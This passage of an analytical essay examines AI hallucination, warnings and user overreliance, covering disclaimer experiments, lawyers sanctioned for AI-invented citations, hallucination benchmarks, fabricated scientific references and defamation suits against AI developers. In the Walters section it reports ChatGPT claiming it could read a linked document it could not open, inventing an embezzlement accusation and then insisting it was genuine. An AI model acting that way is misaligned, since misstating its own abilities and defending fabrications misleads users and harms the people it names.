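The two more elaborate measures reduced overreliance most, but participants also seemed to reject correct advice more often. Only the disclaimer improved the balance, making participants 1.62 times as likely to follow correct advice as incorrect advice, compared with 1.17 times with the advice alone.

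This is the best result for disclaimers in any of these experiments, but it is fragile. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly. On a second task, guessing the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the disclaimer did not clearly improve the balance. Each person answered only four questions in all, and Bo and colleagues expected the effect to weaken as users got used to the message, a decline they compared to alarm fatigue.

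The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could do what the disclaimer said. The experiment shows that a reminder to verify can make people think more carefully, but it can't show whether they would check a database.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can even create overconfidence. But it is based on 52 people's ratings of their own trust, and it does not measure whether they noticed or read the disclaimers. The larger experiments do not support the idea that a notice does harm.

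### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, many models stopped producing them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 medical questions three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

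| Year of the models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did become less common, but the fall was less smooth than the table suggests. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. If the nine models from that year count equally, it accounts for more than six points of their 7.5% average. Most of the others added almost none. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave no disclaimers at all.

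Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their own results, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from 2025, added disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image.

The older disclaimers weren't well placed either. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a confident mistake could do serious harm.

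GPT-4's rate was 16.5%, which is surprising because OpenAI's grading rubric had required a disclaimer on medical advice. Some of the 500 questions may have counted as requests for information rather than advice, and the study left out the rubric's other requirement, encouraging the user to consult a professional. The study also used the models' developer interface, so it would not have captured any standing notice on a chatbot's website.

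OpenAI had worried that users would stop paying attention to a model's caution. In medicine, much of the explicit caution disappeared before anyone could find out whether they would. Developers don't publish enough about their training to show why it disappeared.

It is less clear how much patients have lost. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they did not test how this would affect readers, and the experiments by Nahar and Bo suggest the effect would be modest. Sharma and colleagues also propose adapting the disclaimer to the seriousness of the question, which seems more promising because a warning that appears only on dangerous questions gives readers a reason to treat those questions differently.

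### Making people think before they accept an answer

A designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of asking users to be careful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

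| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The last column combines the three slower designs, including the one that required people to answer first. With these designs, people followed the wrong advice on the ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. The three worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a half-minute pause. Displaying the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure didn't detectably help.

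The slower designs barely changed the overall score. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse when it was right, which is the same tradeoff that hedging involves. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who saw no advice.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such designs. Participants who did better on the questions the AI got wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work clearly did better with these designs when the AI was wrong.

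Answering first is little help to someone like Schwartz, who had no answer to give. Opening the source first would suit legal research better. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging an AI's answer: the source document alone, the document with an AI-written explanation, and the document with selected extracts. The explanation made people accept more answers and trust the AI more. The extracts made people accept fewer answers, and they seem to have rejected some correct ones. Adding more AI-written text therefore seems the wrong way to get people to check.

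Showing the source is not enough either, since the dermatologists in Chanda's study could see the cited passages and still missed errors.

### Lawyers who had already been warned

When *Mata* made headlines in 2023, Willison hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. In May 2025, he called that naive. Charlotin's database then had 116 cases from 12 countries, including 20 cases from that month. It has since grown to about twenty times that size.

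Schwartz pleaded ignorance in 2023. Later lawyers have tended to offer other explanations, often blaming colleagues, as in *Crabill*, or paperwork. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), describes an assistant US attorney who filed fabricated quotations and told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had concealed his use of AI and knowingly violated his duty of candour. Explanations like these are poor evidence of why a lawyer didn't check, since the lawyer is usually trying to avoid a penalty.

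In June 2025, the English High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with another case about false citations. The court noted that lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI, but Dame Victoria Sharp held that guidance on its own was insufficient. She called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make sure lawyers follow it.

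According to Brinsa, the July 2025 policy of the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. Richard Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used it to help draft a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself.

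In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief attributed invented quotations and legal propositions to real cases. The next day, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He first blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check but later accepted full responsibility. The judge, Lori Will, ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. She saw no point in sending him on a course about AI, because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own course.

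Few lawyers could have received more warnings than Rollo. He knew that somebody had to check the citations, and he assigned the job. The check itself failed, as it had in *Mata* and *Lacey*. Rollo would have learned nothing new from another notice on the screen. A rule that whoever signs a brief must open every case it cites might have helped if it had been enforced.

Still, Rollo's case can't show that warnings generally fail. When a warning works, a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, and no court hears about it. To use Willison's comparison with inoculation, if nearly everyone in a town is vaccinated, most of the people who catch the disease will be vaccinated, even if the vaccine prevents the great majority of cases. Similarly, nearly every lawyer had heard by 2026 that chatbots invent cases, so nearly every lawyer in Charlotin's database would have been warned.

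The experiments give some reason to think these unseen successes occur. Even the vague notice Nahar tested raised detection of false answers by six to nine percentage points. Across the many thousands of lawyers who use AI, an improvement that size would prevent many bad filings and still leave many for judges to find. The growing number of court decisions doesn't refute this, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too.

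A large law firm could test this more directly by requiring a random half of its teams to open every cited case before filing, giving the rest only the usual reminder, and checking the citations in both groups' drafts. A database search would make fabricated cases easy to count, but someone would have to read the real ones to check that they were cited accurately.

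## Have better models made the danger smaller?

OpenAI claimed in the GPT-4 card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who find a model reliable stop checking it. The best models now give far fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions than the best models of 2025 did, and courts wrote fewer decisions about AI-invented material as 2026 went on. AI-assisted court filings are therefore probably less likely to contain fabricated cases than they used to be. It is much harder to say whether subtler errors have become rarer, because hardly anyone counts them.

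### How trust could cancel an improvement

The number of errors that get through depends on the model and on the people checking it:

unnoticed errors per document = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught by checking)

Suppose a model puts an invented case into 20% of the briefs it drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of these cases before filing. The court then receives an invented case in 2% of briefs. Now suppose a better model makes the mistake in only 4% of briefs, but lawyers trust it more and catch only half. The court still receives an invented case in 2% of briefs. If the lawyers caught only a quarter, the figure would rise to 3%, and the better model would be more dangerous, as OpenAI warned.

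The harm from growing trust is limited, because nobody can miss more than 100% of a model's errors. Lawyers who miss 10% of errors could come to miss ten times that share, but people who already miss half can at most double theirs. For them, a model that makes fewer than half as many errors is an improvement, however careless they become. When the AI was wrong in Kim's experiment on medical questions, participants who saw no hedges ended up with its answer about two-thirds of the time. For people like that, cutting the error rate by more than a third would outweigh a total loss of vigilance. OpenAI's claim therefore applies mainly to careful users, such as professionals whose job is to review the output.

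A fall in the share of errors that people catch doesn't prove that they have become careless, either. Suppose 100 briefs contain 20 invented cases, 18 obvious and two subtle, and lawyers catch all the obvious ones and miss both subtle ones. A better model then stops making 16 of the obvious mistakes. Lawyers who work as before now catch two errors out of four, so their success rate drops from 90% to 50%, as in the first example. This time the better model has removed only errors that the lawyers would have caught anyway.

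A researcher could separate the two explanations by planting identical errors in the output of a reliable model and an unreliable one, then checking whether people catch fewer of them in the reliable model's work. Chanda's trial with dermatologists used one system with one error rate, so it can't distinguish between them.

### How often models are wrong in tests

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early experiments, from 2023 to 2025, language models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. The range is wide partly because the experiments tested different models at different times.

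UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. These two sets of figures do not establish a trend, because a legal tool can hallucinate by misdescribing a real ruling as well as by inventing one. A rare error can do as much damage as a common one. Legaltech News' *Legal AI Tools Hallucinate Less* (2026) warned lawyers against filing citations unchecked, however reliable the tool may seem.

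Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten commercial models produce 69,557 citations in four academic fields and checked them against three databases. None of the models gave citations unless the prompt asked for them, just as ChatGPT cited no cases in *Mata* until Schwartz asked for some. Naser also trained a simple program to recognise invented citations from their text alone. Given one invented and one real citation from a model that was not used in its training, the program would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. Invented citations evidently still differ from real ones in small ways that a reader might not notice.

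The testing firm Artificial Analysis has published more recent results for many models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. The model can't search for anything and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

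The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. It means that the model guessed, and got it wrong, on half of the questions that it could not answer correctly. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions it failed to answer correctly gives its wrong answers as a share of all questions, which appears in the last column here:

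| Model and date of results | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

The 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The share of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

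GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about half the questions, while Google's two Gemini 4 models did so for one in twenty or fewer. Most of that improvement came from declining to answer. Opus 5.5 knew more than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's claim should make us worry about this kind of model, because its users get correct answers more often and may conclude that they no longer need to check. Carbon also knew more than Argon and gave about twice as many wrong answers, so a more knowledgeable model isn't always safer.

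OpenAI's models have not improved steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a four-point rise in accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

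The questions had changed in between. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. But GPT-6 Astra scored 51% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, so the change probably made little difference to that model's score, at least.

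A higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it had fewer questions left to guess on. For example, a model with 60% correct answers and a 50% hallucination rate gets 20% of all questions wrong, while one with 70% correct answers and a 59% rate gets just under 18% wrong.

Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to its reliability. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored better on their test than some newer models that outperformed it on other tasks. OpenAI's claim assumes that models become more truthful, but they don't automatically do so as they become more capable.

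These rates don't predict how often models will err in everyday use. The questions are unusually hard and the models can't search, so people with ordinary questions and a search tool should see fewer errors. But few users tell a chatbot that no answer is better than a wrong one, and Schwartz came close to telling ChatGPT the opposite when he asked it for "more cases".

### What later system cards report

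A developer could use its system cards to report how often the model is wrong and how often users notice. In the GPT-4o System Card (2024), OpenAI concentrated on the risks of a model that can speak and listen. More than 100 outsiders tested the model, about twice as many as for GPT-4. The card's table of risks includes imitating someone's voice, identifying a speaker, and guessing a person's intelligence from a recording.

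For text and images, OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had found no risks beyond those in its cards for GPT-4 and the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The footnote avoids repetition, but it doesn't show whether hallucination had become more or less common, because a risk already in those cards would not count as new either way.

OpenAI still used hedging as a safeguard in GPT-4o, training the model to answer questions about a speaker's accent with wording such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent". It also trained the model to refuse questions that a voice can't answer. In OpenAI's tests, the share of these questions the model handled properly rose from 60% to 84%. The tests measured whether the model followed the policy, not whether a listener would treat a hedged answer with more caution.

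The SimpleQA figures that OpenAI published in 2025 are more useful because they separate wrong answers from refusals, but they too cover only the error rate. A company that runs a chatbot can presumably see how often users open the sources the chatbot cites. Publishing that figure for successive models would give some idea of whether people check answers less often as models improve.

### Why did the number of court decisions fall?

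According to Robert, Charlotin's database contained 462 court decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. By 23 November, it had 117 from the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue".

The fourth-quarter figure is low partly because it covers only the first 54 days. At the same pace, the quarter would end with about 200 decisions, not much more than half the number in the third quarter.

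The latest quarters are also the least complete, because Charlotin keeps finding decisions long after judges write them. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 entries for earlier years. In late December 2025, the database held only 712 entries, so he must have added about 230 older decisions since then, raising the total for those years by about a third. (If the quarterly figures went by the date he added an entry, the December total would have been about 944.) The fall from the first quarter to the third is only 19%, so late additions could erase it if more of them belong to the third quarter than to the first.

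The growth of the whole list provides another check because it includes both old and new decisions. The list grew by about 160 entries a month from late December to mid-May, about 150 a month from then until 12 October, and about 110 a month over the next six weeks. This supports a real slowdown, although six weeks is a short time and Charlotin may have searched less during it.

The delay between filing and ruling complicates his explanation. Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* almost four months after the March filing, and the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled on the order in *Payne* about eight months after the trial judge issued it. Many of the decisions from the third quarter of 2026 must therefore concern documents written in the spring or earlier, with the models available then.

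Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, too late for that model to have much effect on third-quarter rulings. The OpenAI model it compared with GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 92%, higher than GPT-5's in 2025. When lawyers name the tool they used, it is most often ChatGPT, so better recall or more frequent refusals to answer seem unlikely to explain the earlier part of the fall. Search is a more plausible explanation, because a chatbot that looks up cases in a database has less need to produce them from memory. AA-Omniscience doesn't test search.

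A constant delay in court decisions could only postpone a fall in their number. But if overworked courts were taking longer to deal with fake citations, the number would dip for a while even if people filed as many as before. Judges who have already dealt with several fake citations may also have stopped writing about every new one, and those they ignore would never reach Charlotin's list. There is no good evidence on how common this is.

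Better checking could also explain the decline. Hicks describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that can check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flag any it can't find. If more lawyers use tools like this, fewer fake cases will reach the courts even if chatbots produce as many as before. Courts have also pressed people to check their filings. Bloomberg Government reported that the Southern District of Texas had a standing order cautioning lawyers and self-represented litigants against using AI without checking the results. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in late May 2026 to require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate.

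A decline in AI use is the least likely explanation. In the survey of summer associates that Hicks cites, the share using AI at work rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026. If lawyers in general also use it more, the share of AI-assisted filings that lead to a decision must have fallen faster than Charlotin's totals.

In Britain, by contrast, Lee's tracker was still growing quickly in the autumn, though the growth may reflect better reporting.

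Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning on decisions that discuss hallucinated citations, which could provide a check on the American trend in Charlotin's list. UNC Law Library found 889 decisions with the warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw on 5 June 2026, when Charlotin's list had about 1,058 American cases. Lexis had nearly as many federal decisions as Charlotin (673 against about 720) but far fewer from state courts. Counting the federal warnings by quarter would show whether the decline appears there too.

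### Are subtler errors replacing fake cases?

Even if fabricated citations are becoming rarer, misrepresented authorities may be taking their place. Law.com raised this possibility on 16 November 2026 in an article linked from Robert's profile of Charlotin. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements. In another 2026 appeal, *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, the Seventh Circuit discussed a fake quotation attributed to a real case.

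These errors survive the usual citation search, and even a quick skim may reassure the lawyer, because the case may well concern a related area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. Hicks sets out what it takes to find each kind of mistake:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
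| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a ruling |
| The argument is weak or gives something away | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Mistakes further down this list usually take more skill or money to find. A self-represented litigant can look up a citation for free, but most citators require a paid subscription.

Hicks also reports on a test of AI-written briefs run by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. An unnecessary concession could lose the case, but it isn't a hallucination, because everything in the brief may be true. An opponent who noticed it would have no reason to complain.

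Correcting a misrepresented authority also takes more work than deleting a fake one. Brinsa says of Rollo's correction in *Leiske* that someone still had to read the cited decisions and compare the argument with them, but that changing the punctuation was easier.

It is less certain that subtle errors are increasing. Suppose courts write 100 decisions in one year, 80 about fabricated cases and 20 about misrepresented ones. The next year they write 60, 40 about fabricated cases and 20 about misrepresented ones. The share of misrepresentations has risen from 20% to 33%, and judges could truthfully say that the problem now often takes that form, even though the number of misrepresentations hasn't changed. To show that one kind of error is replacing the other, somebody would have to count each kind separately over time, and Charlotin's quarterly totals combine them.

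LoDuca's March 2023 filing in *Mata* already contained misrepresentation, but the invented cases got nearly all the attention. As lawyers and judges get used to looking up citations, they may simply be noticing more of the errors that remain.

If better models mainly remove fake cases, they remove the errors easiest to catch. People will then catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, as in the example with 18 obvious errors and two subtle ones. This would make each remaining error more dangerous, as OpenAI warned. But the total danger would grow only if people also stopped reading the cases or the subtle errors became more common.

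### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a much larger sample than court decisions, and researchers can check the references without waiting for someone to complain. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases. They then used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references and correct badly extracted titles, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar.

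A missing title doesn't prove that a reference is fake, because databases have gaps and software sometimes garbles a title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many titles were missing before chatbots became popular and counted only the excess above that level. They did not label any particular reference as invented. These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Invented references, as a share of all references | Number that month |
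|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate the total for 2025 at 146,932, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and the numbers had not begun to level off, even though models were improving and more tools could search for sources. They suggest that the new tools may have contributed, because search features and research assistants can supply citations automatically.

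This doesn't show that the models were getting worse, because the share of invented references also depends on how many references people get from AI and how often authors catch the fakes. Suppose that in one year, 2% of references come from a chatbot, half of those are fake, and authors catch 90% of the fakes. Fakes then make up 0.1% of published references. Two years later, 20% of references come from a chatbot, a tenth of those are fake, and authors catch 80% of the fakes. Fakes now make up 0.4% of published references, four times the earlier share, even though the chance that a chatbot reference ends up as a fake in print has fallen from 5% to 2%.

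OpenAI's claim that overreliance grows with a model's reach fits this pattern better than its claim about truthfulness. Zhao and colleagues couldn't see the references that authors deleted, so the data can't show whether authors became less careful.

Most of the fake references were scattered across many papers, a few at a time, among mostly genuine ones. That makes them harder to spot, and OpenAI had warned of the same problem with false statements that appear among accurate ones. Authors who cited fake references also tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named authors of these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers.

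The audit found that moderators and journals miss most invented references. Submissions rejected by arXiv moderators contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to publication in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Moderators don't set out to check references, and peer reviewers may not either. Since journals already miss about 85%, growing trust in AI could make their review only slightly worse, while a model that invented half as many references would clearly help.

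The audit ends in August 2025, before the number of court decisions started to fall, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Court decisions were also rising quickly in 2025. An update covering 2026 would show whether invented references have started to decline in science too.

Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem. They think citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't make is more common and harder to detect, which is also the worry in law. They expect errors of this kind to be more frequent in legal filings, government reports and clinical documents, where checking is harder, but their data cover only scientific papers.

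Looking up a title may become a less reliable way to check that a work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for works that match no real publication. An author who searches for a fake title may find such an entry and take it as confirmation.

Something similar briefly happened in law after Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his sanctions ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis initially imported its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Since then, only one other court has cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer over hallucinated cases.

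## Does a warning change who is responsible?

A published warning can help the company that wrote it and count against a user who read it. In 2025, OpenAI's notices about false answers helped it defeat a defamation claim in Georgia, but a lawyer who has seen the same notices can hardly claim not to have known the risk after citing an AI-invented case in a court filing. Courts in Delaware and Munich have since been less willing to treat a notice as decisive, and two European laws prioritize safe design over warnings.

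### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT about a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had sued the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the conversation in detail. It is one side's version, but it quotes the chat log and Riehl's testimony.

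Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When he sent the link again, it apologised and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. Riehl asked whether it could read the document. It answered yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant. Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, had never been the treasurer.

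Riehl had the real complaint and could see that the summary was wrong. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He also phoned the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. When he challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. OpenAI had described this tendency to stand by errors in the GPT-4 system card seven weeks earlier, although Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo. He never published the accusation, but Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

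Riehl had received several warnings. OpenAI's terms of use, which he accepted again that day when he bought a subscription, said that answers might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and advised users to check them. The line below the text box said that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information. Nahar later tested a warning with nearly the same wording.

### How much the ruling depended on the warnings

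Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her order at length. She gave three reasons, each of them enough to defeat the claim:

1. The statement was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed it without trying to verify it, and Riehl did not believe it.
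2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
3. Walters had suffered no damage, as he admitted in his testimony.

The warnings mattered most to the first reason. But Cason also relied on Riehl's earlier experience with false answers, and on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. These statements are more useful than a general notice under every answer because they help the reader identify which answers are wrong. If ChatGPT can't open a link, any summary it gives of the linked document must be invented.

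ChatGPT then contradicted that warning by saying yes when Riehl asked whether it could read the document. Dori (2025) reports in *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* that the order cited expert testimony blaming Riehl's "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings about its limitations". That seems harsh, given ChatGPT's answer.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that the warnings also counted as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. Walters argued that releasing a product known to invent facts was negligent in itself. Judge Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

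Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard that a court will judge it by. The same testimony would be harder to give today, because Google's latest models guess far less often than OpenAI's in Artificial Analysis's tests.

Walters would have lost even if OpenAI had published no warnings, because he had no damages and the only reader, Riehl, didn't believe the story. His case is therefore weak evidence that a warning protects a developer. Riehl also checked the output, as OpenAI advised. A reader like Schwartz, who had little experience with ChatGPT and believed what it gave him, would be a much harder test of whether warnings protect developers.

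Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, questions whether disclaimers will count as much in court as people come to trust AI more. If users increasingly take its answers as fact, a court will find it harder to say that a reasonable user would not do so. Tedone expects a claim like Walters's to be hard to win in England too, but mainly because the claimant would have to show serious harm to their reputation.

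### Claims that a warning did not end

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools. The statements included accusations of sexual assault and claims that he had a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but it asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it warns users that its AI can be inaccurate.

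The judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused on 24 July 2026, writing that the court could not yet tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the statements had seen them (Adams, 2026). In *Walters*, the judge already had evidence that settled those questions before ruling.

Starbuck's claim is also stronger than Walters's in other ways. Delaware law does not require him to prove that readers believed the statements. He says he had been complaining to Google since December 2023, and that its legal department received two letters before any of the 22 statements appeared. A company can learn of a particular mistake from a complaint and have a chance to correct it, whereas a general warning shows only that the company knows its system makes mistakes.

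The ruling leaves open whether Google is liable, because at this stage Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations if they were conceivably true. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable while relying on its output. Google's argument is stronger, since a chatbot asked for such a figure could easily invent one, but Adams left the issue for later in the case.

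A claim by the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric may be a better test of the harm. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. If it can prove that customers cancelled because they believed the summary, it will have shown both belief and a resulting loss, which Walters lacked. By January 2026, the two sides were still arguing over which court should hear the case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge found Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court.

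In its ruling against Google, the Munich court rejected outright the company's defense that the AI label and links told readers to check for themselves. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's name and the German word for a fraud scheme produced an AI Overview that described the publisher as known for dubious practices. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that some of the overview's claims appeared in none of the pages it cited. The judges compared its readers to people who see only a newspaper's front page, where the newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

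The judges treated the summary as Google's own content, according to the editors' headnotes to the LG München I decision. They issued a preliminary order for Google to stop repeating the claims, so the publisher did not have to prove a financial loss. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges expected users to understand that such summaries draw on other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own statements. The two courts applied different areas of law, but they also disagreed about how ordinary people read an AI summary. That is partly a factual question that experiments could help answer. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues,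 readers overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, which fits the Munich court's assumption better.

### What a warning means for a lawyer

For lawyers, a warning mostly removes an excuse. The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, on 29 July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most American states have adopted in some form. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that regulators in several states, including Florida and California, had already issued their own guidance.

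UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, candour towards courts and supervision among the duties it covers. Lawyers already had these duties, and the opinion explains how they apply when a lawyer uses AI.

Competence requires a "reasonable understanding" of the technology, according to Foley & Lardner's *ABA says lawyers must understand AI*. A lawyer can draw on others' expertise but has to keep up as the tools change. A lawyer who pleaded ignorance today, as Schwartz did in 2023, would also be admitting to a lack of competence.

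How much a lawyer needs to check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts in full, they may not need to read the rest. This is sensible, as long as the lawyer tests the tool again when the developer changes the model. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the analysis and citations before submitting them and correct any misstatements of law, so checking that a case exists is not enough.

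The duty of candour works differently, because it forbids *knowingly* making a false statement to a court or failing to correct one. A lawyer who believes an invented case is real has not yet broken this duty, though the lawyer may already have been incompetent. Once the other side reports that the case can't be found, the lawyer has to look into it and correct the record. In *Mata*, Castel likewise based his finding of bad faith against Schwartz on what Schwartz did after Avianca's reply.

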